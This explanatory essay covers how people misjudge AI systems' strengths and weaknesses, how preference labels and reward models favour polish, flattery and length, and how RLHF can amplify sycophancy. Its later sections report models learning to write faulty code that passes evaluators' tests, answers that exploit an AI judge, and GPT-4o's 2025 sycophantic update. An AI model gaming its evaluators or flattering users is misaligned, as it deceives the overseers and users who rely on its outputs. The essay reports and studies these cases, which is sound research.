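Finding more errors doesn't necessarily settle whether h is true. Suppose five pages have wrong totals. If each error requires a separate typing slip, and each page had an even chance of one, the second engineer's belief in h falls to 22 percent. But if a single fault in the file-conversion software could explain all five, and the engineer had given that fault an even chance, belief in h stays at 82 percent. A single explanation for all the errors preserves belief in h much better than separate explanations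 do, because its improbability counts only once.

People readily produce such explanations. Papakonstantinou, Leong and Lagnado (2024), in *Humans generate auxiliary hypotheses to resolve conflicts in observational data*, repeated and extended an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They gave 119 adults a psychologist's sketch of a student, Tom W., as an orderly person with little sympathy for others. Participants predicted his field of study and then learned that he was training to teach disabled children. Asked to explain this, 75 percent invented a link, for instance that Tom had had a hard childhood and wanted to help. Only 8 percent questioned the sketch, although they had all been told that the tests behind it were of uncertain validity.

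The subject of the scenario made a large difference. In one about the physical world, 60 percent questioned the original report and 35 percent invented an explanation, compared with 37 and 52 percent across all three scenarios. The study shows how easily people can keep a doubtful report by adding to the story, though it doesn't show that their additions were unreasonable, since Tom may well have had a hard childhood. Evaluators who explain an AI system's behavior as they would a person's may be in danger of doing the same.

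### Choices that shape the evidence

So far the data have come from a fixed source, but evaluators choose what to check, and their beliefs influence that choice. If the evaluator who assumes a uniform success rate thinks traps are no different from other items, and traps take longer to check, it makes sense to check fewer of them. Suppose traps fall from 10 to 2 percent of the sample. The estimated success rate then rises from 90 to 94 percent, even though the system and its users haven't changed.

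Esponda and Pouzo's Berk-Nash equilibrium, named for Berk's result and the Nash equilibrium of game theory, describes where this process can settle. Each person does what seems best given their beliefs, and those beliefs diverge as little as their model allows from the data their own actions generate, so they see no reason to change their actions or their beliefs.

One of their examples is an instructor who praises or criticizes a student's first performance and then watches a second. The two performances are actually independent, and nothing the instructor says affects them. A student who did badly will therefore usually do better next time, and one who did well will usually do worse, which is regression to the mean. The instructor doesn't account for this and assumes that the second performance equals the first, plus an effect of praise or criticism, plus chance.

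Suppose the instructor starts by praising above-average performances and criticizing the rest. Within this model, the best fit is that criticism raises the next performance by about 0.8 standard deviations and praise lowers it by the same amount. This gives the instructor a reason to criticize more. In equilibrium, the instructor criticizes even some above-average work, up to the point where the embarrassment of calling good work bad outweighs the imagined benefit.

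This instructor uses both praise and criticism and sees every result, so more practice or more experiments of the same kind wouldn't help, but changing the model would. Esponda and Pouzo note that if the instructor's model let any fraction of the first performance carry over to the second, instead of assuming that all of it does, the instructor would learn from the same observations that the fraction is zero and that praise and criticism have no effect.

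The bridge engineer has a different problem. An engineer who never checks the sums has no evidence that could contradict a belief about them. Here, an experiment as simple as adding up a few columns could expose the error, but the engineer has no reason to run it as long as the sums seem safe.

A Berk-Nash equilibrium always exists in the finite settings Esponda and Pouzo study, but people may not reach it. In another of their examples, a seller with a wrong idea of demand chooses between a high and a low price, and each price produces sales figures that make the other look better. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, also note that the actions of a learner with a wrong model sometimes never settle. An evaluator who keeps switching between two checking routines may therefore be relying on a wrong assumption, just like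 one who never changes.

### When people should revise, and when they do

Like the students who kept the meteor theory, astronomers have sometimes been right to keep a belief despite contrary evidence. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Le Verrier and Adams kept the theory and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and astronomers found Neptune where their calculations placed it. Le Verrier later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit with another unseen planet, Vulcan. Several astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, but it doesn't exist, and Einstein's general relativity eventually explained the orbit.

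Le Verrier reasoned the same way both times, so we can't tell the good excuse from the bad one by the reasoning alone. Gershman concludes that resisting contrary evidence is not in itself a sign of irrationality. A rational person will resist if the central belief has strong support and a few plausible auxiliary hypotheses would explain the anomaly well. Gershman leaves open whether people reason like this, and motives such as pride could produce the same behavior.

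Testing the excuse separately helps. In the 1920s, Rutherford's and Pettersson's laboratories disagreed about whether certain experiments produced charged particles, which observers detected as faint flashes on a screen. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick had Pettersson's assistants count flashes in conditions where there could be no particles, and they reported as many as before. This showed that the observers were unreliable, without assuming which laboratory was right about the physics. The engineer who blames a typing slip could similarly ask for the system's original file.

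Revision is harder when the wrong belief is about what kinds of explanation are possible. Psychologists call this a higher-order belief, and the evaluator's assumption of a uniform success rate is one. Most three-year-olds have such a belief about illness: they don't accept that a feeling can cause a stomach ache. In *Teaching three-and-a-half-year-olds to revise their beliefs given ambiguous evidence*, Bonawitz, Fischer and Schulz read children a story about an animal that felt worried every morning, ate a different food each time, and always got a stomach ache. Only the worry was present every time, but 82 percent of the children blamed the food.

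Eighty of these children then heard five more storybooks over two weeks, in four groups of 20. The first group practiced picking out the cause that recurs, in stories that never mentioned feelings. The second group's stories showed classrooms in which most of the characters had a bodily reaction to an emotion, and the third group heard simple accounts of how the brain could produce such reactions. The control group heard stories about feelings with no bodily effects. Afterward, the researchers asked every child why a puppy, nervous on its first day of school, had a sore stomach. The puppy's nerves were mentioned by 50 percent of the children who practiced with recurring causes, 40 percent of those who heard the classroom stories, 55 percent of those who heard the accounts of the brain, and 15 percent of the control group.

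The groups were small, the difference for the classroom stories was not quite significant, and a second story like the first produced no clear differences between groups. The first group's result is still the most relevant to evaluators. These children's practice had taught them nothing about feelings and illness, so they probably relied on the two test stories, which the control group had heard too. They seem to have become better at using evidence they already had. It is less clear how general the change was. An earlier study suggested that four- and five-year-olds had accepted only that worry can upset a stomach, not that feelings can affect the body in other ways.

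*How children revise their beliefs in light of reasons* (2022), a study of 131 four- and five-year-olds, reports that these older children also considered how strong their own evidence was and how good the reasons for the other view were before changing their minds. Existing theories still affect what children look for. In *Children balance theories and evidence in exploration, explanation, and learning* (2012), Bonawitz, van Schijndel and colleagues found that children of about seven with different theories of balance explored the same block differently after seeing identical evidence.

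To revise a structural assumption, evaluators must give the better explanation some probability, however small. They also need to see cases on which the two explanations disagree and record the feature that separates them, and they can't have an untested excuse that covers every failure. In the trap example, suppose an evaluator is 99 percent sure of a uniform rate of 90 percent but gives a 1 percent chance to separate rates of 95 and 45 percent. If the evaluator records which items are traps, about 60 items will typically make the two hypotheses equally likely, and another 60 will put the odds at about 99 to 1 in favor of separate rates. If the evaluator doesn't record this, both hypotheses predict the same 90 percent, and the odds won't change, even after a million items.

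## What do people wrongly assume about where AI systems succeed and fail?

An evaluator who suspects that a system does worse on some items than on others still has to guess which ones. Most people guess from their experience of other people, and expect the system to struggle with whatever a person would find hard. The bridge engineer did this when treating four pages of correct mathematics as evidence that the sum was right.

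### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Dreyfuss and Raux break human projection into two beliefs. The first is that a system has a single level of ability, θ, in a subject such as mathematics, and that each task has a single level of difficulty, δ. The chance of success, p(θ, δ), rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Designers of school tests assume much the same when they estimate a pupil's proficiency from a set of answers.

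The second belief concerns which tasks are difficult. If δ_H is a task's difficulty for people and δ_A its difficulty for the AI system, a person who projects acts as if the difficulty for the system were

λδ_H + (1 − λ)δ_A,

where λ, the degree of projection, lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the person sees the system's difficulties as they are, and at 1 they simply use the human ones. A Bayesian could arrive at this formula by taking human difficulty as a first guess and adjusting it after a noisy clue about the system. The noisier the clue, the larger λ will be.

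The model also implies that results differ in how much they reveal. Success on a hard task is stronger evidence of high ability than success on an easy one, and failure on an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failure on a hard one. Suppose an evaluator thinks a system is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong system would get 99 percent of easy tasks and 80 percent of hard tasks right, and a weak one 90 percent of easy tasks and 20 percent of hard ones. Bayes' rule then gives these beliefs after a single result:

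| Result | Chance that the system is strong | Expected success on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 50% |
| Success on a hard task | 80% | 68% |
| Success on an easy task | 52% | 51% |
| Failure on a hard task | 20% | 32% |
| Failure on an easy task | 9% | 25% |

After one success on a hard task, the evaluator expects 97 percent success on easy tasks and may see little point in checking them. These conclusions are sensible about a person but wrong about a system whose errors are unrelated to how hard people find a task, because an error on an easy task is then no worse a sign than an error on a hard one.

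### ChatGPT and school mathematics

To test the model, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks where how hard people found a question didn't predict how well an AI system did on it. They took 414 multiple-choice questions from TIMSS, an international series of school mathematics tests, and measured each question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82 percent correctly, compared with 67 percent for the average person. But it failed roughly one in five of both the questions people found easy and those they found hard, and difficulty for people explained only 0.2 percent of the variation in its results.

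The researchers then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's success on ten of these questions, and another 222 to predict the success of a randomly chosen person. All participants tried each question themselves first. For every ten-point increase in human difficulty, predicted success fell by about 6.6 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Participants expected ChatGPT to get about 90 percent of the easiest questions right and 65 percent of the hardest.

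Participants' average estimate for ChatGPT was 80 percent, almost exactly its true score, but they overestimated its accuracy on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones. An employer who asked evaluators only about a system's overall accuracy would have missed these errors.

The shallower slope for ChatGPT might mean that people project only partly. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest instead that people think machines are better at mathematics in general. Among the tenth of participants most optimistic about other people, the slope was 3.5 points, nearly the same as for ChatGPT.

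Participants next estimated ChatGPT's chance of answering a hard question correctly, saw how it had done on a different question, and revised their estimate. The revisions were consistent with the theoretical model. In regression estimates, seeing ChatGPT succeed on a very hard question raised expectations by about 13 points more than seeing it succeed on a very easy one. Seeing it fail on a hard question lowered them by about 5 points less than seeing it fail on an easy one. The second effect may be smaller because people also learn directly from similar tasks. Failure on one hard question is a reason to expect failure on another, which would partly offset the larger drop in expectations after an easy failure.

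### What sixty results did not correct

Because one result is little to go on, Dreyfuss and Raux also showed people many results. They built a set of grade-school problems and a set of high-school problems. The AI system answered 66 percent correctly in both sets, while people answered 78 percent of the grade-school problems and 23 percent of the high-school problems correctly. For each of 60 problems, participants chose either a person or the system to solve it, then saw whether their pick succeeded. They then chose who would do ten more problems of each kind.

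The best choice is to give the grade-school problems to people and the high-school problems to the system. Someone who projects fully can't settle on that division, because they would reason that if the system beats people on hard problems, it has higher ability and must beat them on easy problems too. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that under full projection only all-or-nothing choices can be a Berk-Nash equilibrium, where beliefs based on a wrong model stop changing. Never using the system is always an equilibrium, because it produces no results that could contradict a low opinion of the system.

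The researchers presented the system to 59 participants as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. Another 58 participants used a "black box" with no human features. After all 60 problems, 34 percent of the Morgan group gave the system everything, compared with 15 percent of the black box group. In the Morgan group, 55 percent chose the best division, compared with 73 percent in the black box group.

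Most participants therefore made the right choice even with Morgan. Those who didn't had little sign of their mistake, because giving everything to the system yields an expected 13.2 correct answers out of 20, against 14.4 for the best division. There is also stronger evidence that a less human presentation discourages people from handing over everything than that it improves their choices. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black box reduced the share who gave the system everything but didn't increase the share who divided the problems correctly. Dreyfuss and Raux concluded that many participants had misjudged which set was hard for people, so they labeled the sets by school level in the second sample.

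### Errors that no person would make

People also apply human standards other than difficulty. Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org, matches each question to a stock of answers checked by the site's staff. When it fails, it typically returns a sound answer to a different question. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, Dewey might return advice on where in the car to install one, or a discussion of baby food brands. Both answers are useless, but a person might conceivably give the first.

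Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents five real exchanges with the chatbot Dewey. The first three answers were useful and the last two useless. Half the parents saw useless answers that other people had rated as fairly reasonable misunderstandings. For the same questions, the other half saw answers that were equally useless but seemed unreasonable. Estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80 percent more in the second group than in the first, and trust fell 75 percent more. When offered a link to either the chatbot or a collection of articles, 39 percent of the second group chose the chatbot, compared with 49 percent of the first. Over the next three weeks, only about six people in the second group (1.3 percent) and fifteen in the first (3.3 percent) used it.

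Dewey measures how similar two texts are differently from a human reader, so a bizarre mismatch doesn't necessarily mean its other answers are poor. The parents had no way to know this. They had seen only five answers, and their inference would have been sensible about a human adviser.

People acting as safety auditors also mark a system down more for implausible errors. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, asked participants to rate a system that highlights people near railway tracks. There was no real system, and Müller had prepared every highlight and miss by hand. In the first of three experiments, 33 participants rated 48 sequences of ten images on a scale from 0 to 100. Perfect detection averaged 95. The average was 66 when the system missed people who were relatively hard to see, and 54 when it missed people in plain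 view. Most of the drop came from missing anyone at all, but making an error that a person wouldn't make lowered the average by another 12 points.

The missed person's position affected ratings most. Müller had told participants that the system couldn't assess danger and only had to detect people. Yet when the missed people were hard to see, ratings averaged 36 if they were on the tracks close to the train and 82 if they were far away and off the tracks. These scenes may have differed in other ways, but the gap is very large. Duration had surprisingly little effect. Missing someone in three of the ten images drew about the same rating as missing them in all ten.

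Evaluators who worry about safety reasonably care most about a person on the tracks, but their rating then combines how well the system detects people with how much a miss would matter. A developer who reads the rating as a measure of detection alone could prefer a worse detector that happened to be tested on safer scenes.

### How people generalize from one answer to another

When people decide whether a model's answer to one question is relevant to its answer to another, they also consider what the questions are about. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) use the term "human generalization function" for how people generalize from one answer to another. They write it as b(x | x′, f), which is a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly, given that the person has seen its answer to question x′.

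To measure it, the researchers ran a survey with questions from 79 tasks in two standard AI benchmarks, on subjects from law and literature to logic puzzles. Participants estimated the chance that a model would answer one question correctly, saw a model's answer to another, and could then revise their estimate. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no revision, so the researchers trained a language model to pick out pairs more likely to change an estimate. They collected 18,972 judgments in all.

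People's revisions were predictable. Given one pair of questions that changed people's minds and one that didn't, a small language model called BERT, trained on the survey, correctly identified which was which about 81 percent of the time. This would not be possible if people generalized in purely personal ways. BERT's predictions also had an asymmetry like the one in the table above. It predicted that a correct answer to a basic question about color would hardly change expectations about a complex chemistry question, but that a wrong answer probably would.

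Because people tend to generalize in similar ways from the answers they see, a more capable model can give worse results in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. One can do only arithmetic, while the other can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who tries the first model learns that it only does arithmetic, uses it only for that, and gets no wrong answers. A user who tries the second concludes that it can do all of mathematics. If that user asks equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus questions, a third of the answers will be wrong.

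The usual benchmark score for a model f is Σ p(x) t(x, f(x)), where p(x) is the fixed share of questions of kind x, and t is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Vafa and colleagues replace p(x) with h(x | f), the share of questions of that kind among those people choose to ask that model. A better model can score lower on their measure than a worse one, which never happens with the usual score.

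Vafa and colleagues compared eight language models with the expectations that BERT predicted people would have. With right and wrong answers weighted equally, GPT-4 matched expectations best, scoring 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the small model Alpaca scored lowest at 0.466. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, as it might for someone who wants near certainty before using a model for medical advice, GPT-4 had the lowest score, 0.379, and Alpaca the highest, 0.392. They conclude that larger models can inspire false confidence.

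That last difference is small, and it comes from BERT's estimate of people's beliefs after a single answer rather than from real decisions to use a model. The calculus example shows that the reversal can happen, but the measurements are much weaker evidence of how often it does.

### Predicting what an AI system will choose

Projection extends to questions without a correct answer. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) reports a January 2025 experiment with 300 Americans. Participants made nine economic decisions, such as how much to bet on a gamble or how much money to share with a stranger. They then predicted what GPT-4o, an AI chatbot, would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus for accurate predictions.

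The researchers measured the result by relative prediction accuracy:

RPA = 1 − |P − Y| / (|P − Y| + |P − X|)

P is the participants' average prediction, Y is the AI system's average choice, and X is the participants' own average choice. An RPA of 1 means that people predicted the system's choice exactly, and 0 means that they predicted what they themselves would choose. With 100 tokens to share, participants gave away 27.3 on average and predicted that the system would give 31.7. GPT-4o gave 48.9. The prediction was 4.4 tokens above the participants' own average and 17.2 below GPT-4o's, a total gap of 21.6, so the RPA is 1 − 17.2/21.6, or about 0.20. That was the best of the nine results, and the worst was 0.08.

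Assuming that AI systems are generally kinder than people wouldn't have corrected participants' predictions. GPT-4o was more generous than people when it shared money, but it cooperated only 10 percent of the time in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other. Participants cooperated 57 percent of the time and predicted that the system would cooperate 51 percent of the time.

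Individual participants also projected their own tastes onto the system. Someone who gave away ten more tokens than average in the 100-token problem predicted that the system would give about 3.5 more. Generous participants also predicted more generosity in a version of the problem they had never faced, so they weren't just repeating their earlier answers. In a second experiment, 300 other people projected their tastes onto fellow participants to a similar extent, but their average predictions were much more accurate because those participants did make choices similar to their own.

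He and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how improving a system can leave its users worse off. If a system's choices are far enough from what users want, even people who overrate it decide for themselves. A modest improvement may persuade them to let the system decide, even though its choices are still worse than their own default choice. An evaluator who overrates the system in the same way would see little need to check the decisions it makes for others.

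The figures for GPT-4o may not hold for later models, and the researchers required it to answer without reasoning first, which could have affected its choices. They think newer models may come closer to what people expect on average. They expect self-projection, in which people assume a system shares their own tastes, to last longer, because people with different tastes can't all be right about the same system.

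### What changes with experience

The evidence suggests that whether evaluators who work with AI systems every day lose such beliefs depends on the feedback they get. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) asked 203 people to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions and to estimate how another person or an AI system had done on each set. (This is Markelle Kelly, not the Kelly of *Humanity's First Exam*.) People who got no feedback expected the AI system to answer 3.0 more questions per set correctly than they did, and another person to answer 0.8 more. They also expected the system's performance to vary less from topic to topic than a person's.

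Other participants learned the true score after every set. They adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets, then slowly. The researchers had matched the AI systems to people with similar scores, yet after all 16 sets, participants still rated the accurate systems about 0.6 questions higher than the equally accurate people.

He and colleagues found no sign that more frequent users of AI tools predicted GPT-4o's choices better or projected their own tastes onto it less. Ordinary use rarely provides a score, so this result need not conflict with the trivia study. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every evening learns nothing about how it would split 100 tokens. He and colleagues also compared different people at one time, and those people may have differed in more than experience. None of these studies followed the same users for months or tested whether what people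 had learned about one model misled them about its successor.

### Does the mismatch remain in 2026?

ChatGPT 3.5 and GPT-4 are outdated, and a current model would probably get nearly all of the school mathematics questions right. Current models may still fail where people expect them to succeed, however, and the prompts in *Humanity's First Exam* test for such failures. One asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

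*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes 136 families of four prompts, each with an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout. The top five models answered at least one prompt correctly in every family, so none of the skills was beyond them. But they were consistently right in 80.5 to 92.4 percent of families, with GPT-6.2 Astra scoring highest.

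Some of that drop would occur even if errors were random. A model that randomly misses 3 percent of questions gets four in a row right about 89 percent of the time. The drop still matters to an evaluator who tries an easy question once, sees a correct answer, and stops checking questions of that kind.

Kelly and colleagues chose the original questions partly for "shock value", meaning that people would be surprised to see a leading model fail them. In effect, they looked for questions where projecting from humans to AI misleads people, so the exam can't show how common such questions are in ordinary work.

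The mismatch is now largest for images. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers on the exam, and extra reasoning time helped far less there than on text. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports a much wider gap on 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1 percent. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6 percent, and Claude Fable 5, which does very well on reasoning and coding tests, solved 3.5 percent. Newer models also make such errors. One question in Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) is whether two more white books would fit on a library shelf shown in a photograph. They would fit in the existing gaps, but Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash each answered incorrectly in all three attempts.

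The evidence is mixed on whether another model's record is a better guide than human difficulty to where a model will succeed. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models with people on published psychology experiments, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tend to match human judgments on the same experiments and depart from them on the same ones. On the visual puzzles, however, the six models' successes overlapped only weakly, so an evaluator who knew which puzzles one model could solve would learn little about which ones another could.

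### When human difficulty is a fair guide

Dreyfuss and Raux don't insist that human projection is a mistake. Most users know very little about how a system works or what its training covered, so it is natural to start from how a person would do. Learning about each kind of task separately takes longer. An evaluator who tracks ten unrelated kinds of task needs about ten times as many results to know each success rate as precisely as a single overall rate. Someone who insists on that much evidence may put off using a system that would have helped. Whether the shortcut is worthwhile depends on how closely the system's failures match what people find difficult in the work at hand.

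People's expectations of AI systems are sometimes accurate. Müller cites earlier studies in which people could often predict when an image classifier would fail, and notes that such systems, like people, struggle with poor light and with small or partly hidden objects. In Vafa and colleagues' comparison, the larger models generally matched people's expectations better than the smaller ones, as long as right and wrong answers counted equally. On the TIMSS questions, how hard a question was for people didn't help predict whether ChatGPT would get it wrong, but people who relied on human difficulty still estimated ChatGPT's overall score well.

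An evaluator can test whether human difficulty predicts a system's errors by recording how hard each item would be for a person and comparing the system's error rates on easy and hard items. This requires checking some of the easy items, which the bridge engineer skipped.

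## How do conspicuous features of an answer distort preference labels?

Evaluators can see an answer's length, layout and tone at a glance, but finding out whether it is correct takes work. A preference label mixes both kinds of judgment in one choice. The formula behind reward models, known as the Bradley-Terry model, shows what can go wrong:

P(A preferred) = σ(u_A − u_B)

Here u is how good an answer seems to the evaluator, and σ turns the difference into a probability, as before. Suppose that

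u = quality + b × polish,

where polish stands for any conspicuous feature, such as headings or a confident tone, and b is the weight evaluators give it.

Suppose one answer to the bridge problem gives the right total in a few terse lines, and another gives a wrong total under neat headings, with a confident summary. The correct answer leads by 1 in quality, and the wrong one leads by 1.5 in polish. Evaluators who ignored polish (b = 0) would choose the correct answer with probability σ(1), or about 73 percent. With b = 1, the correct answer trails by 0.5 and wins only σ(−0.5), or about 38 percent, of comparisons. Evaluators choose the wrong answer more often than the correct one once b exceeds two-thirds.

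Adding evaluators then makes a wrong majority verdict more likely. A majority of 11 independent evaluators picks the correct answer about 20 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 does so less than 1 percent of the time. More labels also make the reward model's scores more precise, but the wrong answer still scores half a point higher because the scores are fitted to the evaluators' choices.

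A reward model can also give weight to polish when evaluators don't. Suppose b = 0, but each extra point of polish in the training data usually comes with about half a point of extra quality. A reward model that can detect headings but can't check arithmetic will predict many of the labels by giving polish a weight of roughly 0.5. It will overrate polished wrong answers, even though no evaluator did. A bias in a reward model is therefore weak evidence of a bias in the people who labeled its data.

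### Confident, well-formatted, long and flattering answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to rate the overall quality of 900 texts, most of them written by AI models, and another group to mark specific errors. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, much more than factual errors did.

The researchers also paired some questions with answers to other questions. Crowdworkers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but also reported more factual errors in them, although their instructions were to judge facts independently of the question. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a first impression of each answer and then expect errors in the ones they dislike.

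In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write either cautiously or with authority. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the answer was assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, so the cautious tone misled them. The researchers also found fewer factual errors in answers written in complex language. Complexity was therefore a useful cue to accuracy for these models, but the crowdworkers' error reports hardly varied with it.

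Ratings of overall quality rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68) and with complexity (0.53). Those correlations don't establish whether a confident tone made answers seem better or better answers seemed more confident. The comparison with Hosking and colleagues' own checks is stronger evidence, though they concede that the checks weren't strictly unbiased.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared people's judgments of answers with reward models' scores. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and four reward models scored the same pairs. The team also examined 2,500 examples of the human choices used to train those reward models.

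Evaluators chose the answer with a list or similar formatting 65.5 percent of the time in training examples where only one answer used it. On the rewritten pairs, people chose the structured version about as often as the reward models did.

Answers with jargon won only 54.4 percent of the training comparisons in which just one answer used it. But on the rewritten pairs, the reward models favored jargon so much more than people did that they disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. They showed a similar gap for vague answers, which make many broad claims instead of a few specific ones.

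Similar overall rates can hide disagreement about flattery. The reward models favored the flattering answer about as often as people did, yet they disagreed with the human majority on about 41 percent of the pairs, so they must often have favored flattery on different pairs. Chatbots used as judges chose the flattering answer 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people.

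Across all five features, people were slightly less likely to choose an answer with more of the feature (correlation −0.12), while a reward model was more likely to choose it (+0.36). The people may have been unusually alert, since they had to justify each choice in writing and the rewriting made the exaggerated feature easy to notice. Ordinary evaluators may be more susceptible, but much of the distortion seems to arise when the reward model learns from the labels.

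Length is the clearest case. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on a standard set of human preferences after randomly swapping some of the labels. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16 with the original labels and rose to 0.39 with half of them swapped. Labels swapped at that rate contain no information about what people preferred, so the models could not have learned from them that longer answers were better.

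### How training amplifies a small lean

Once a reward model favors a feature, training can make that feature much more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mathematics for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's belief even when the belief is false. If r(y) is the score of an answer y, RLHF would ideally end with a model that gives each answer with probability

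π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(βr(y)),

where π₀(y) is the answer's probability before training, and β measures how strongly training pursues high scores over staying close to the original model.

Suppose the original model agrees with a user's false belief in 20 percent of its answers, and every agreeing answer scores half a point higher than every correction. This lead, the same as the polished bridge answer's, corresponds to evaluators choosing the agreeing answer over the correction 62 percent of the time. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.5β). The share of agreeing answers rises to 29 percent at β = 1, 65 percent at β = 4 and 97 percent at β = 10, so a modest majority among evaluators can produce near-constant agreement in the model.

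Real scores vary from answer to answer, and under strong optimization the highest scores matter more than the average. A few flattering answers with very high scores can make sycophancy more common even if corrections score higher on average. But if the original model almost never agrees with a false belief, mild optimization hardly changes that.

Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on factual questions to which they added a user's mistake, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. When the researchers generated new answers and picked the highest-scoring one, having more candidates increased agreement with the mistake on those questions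 and reduced it on the others.

Shapira and colleagues attribute sycophancy to the preferences in the data rather than to a failure in learning them. But their theory assumes unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to fit any pattern, and the results on jargon and length suggest that real reward models add distortions of their own. The 30 to 40 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how often evaluators favor flattery.

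Evaluators might favor answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kind, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues offer this as a conjecture and haven't tested it. If it's correct, it would be a reason to worry about ratings from a chatbot's users, who judge answers to their own questions.

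### When approval rises and accuracy doesn't

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this kind of training makes wrong answers more convincing to people. For programming, the researchers recruited ten students, who had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. In a pilot, the students mostly wrote a few simple tests, an average of 2.4 per program. The researchers imitated this by rewarding a model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem.

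After training, the students' approval rate for the model's programs rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. The approval rate for wrong programs rose by 18.3 points. The model had learned to write faulty programs that passed all the students' tests, and its code had become harder to read. The students' method of checking made sense only if programs that handle simple inputs usually handle difficult ones too, and training had made that less true.

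In a second task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long passage. The researchers trained two versions of the model, each with a different reward model. Approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 points, again with almost no gain in correctness. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent with one reward model and from 46.7 to 70.2 percent with the other.

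In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe serious problems they later found in the code behind these results. In the question-answering task, the reward models never saw the passage, so they couldn't tell whether an answer was right. The model being trained saw only the beginning of the passage, and in about 86 to 88 percent of cases that part didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The model therefore had little chance to learn to be correct, though it could still learn to sound convincing. In the programming task, the code cut short roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

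When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model that reasoned before answering, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. They repeated only one of the three experiments and didn't rerun the human study. They accept that optimizing for approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that Wen and colleagues measured how strong that incentive is in ordinary RLHF. The original figures are better read as showing what happens when a reward depends on presentation and has almost no connection to the truth.

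Wang (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, although the judge was a language model rather than a person. Wang trained small models on school mathematics and rewarded them when the judge believed an answer was correct. With one mid-sized judge, acceptance of the larger model's answers rose from 69 to 90 percent, while the model's accuracy went from 61 to 59 percent. Rewarding the same model for answers that were actually correct raised its accuracy by about 5 points, so it could have improved. The smaller model showed no clear gain even with the correct reward, so its flat accuracy is weak evidence about the judge.

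The most capable judge was the hardest to fool, but it still accepted many wrong answers. In one case, it accepted an answer from a model that had correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then added these up to 31 instead of 41.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users' approval misled OpenAI when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people were using. The company finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, explains how the update passed the company's checks.

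The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes user feedback probably made the sycophancy worse, because such feedback can favor agreeable answers.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good. A small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, seemed to like it. But some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. Their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and they didn't explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but no test required for release measured it.

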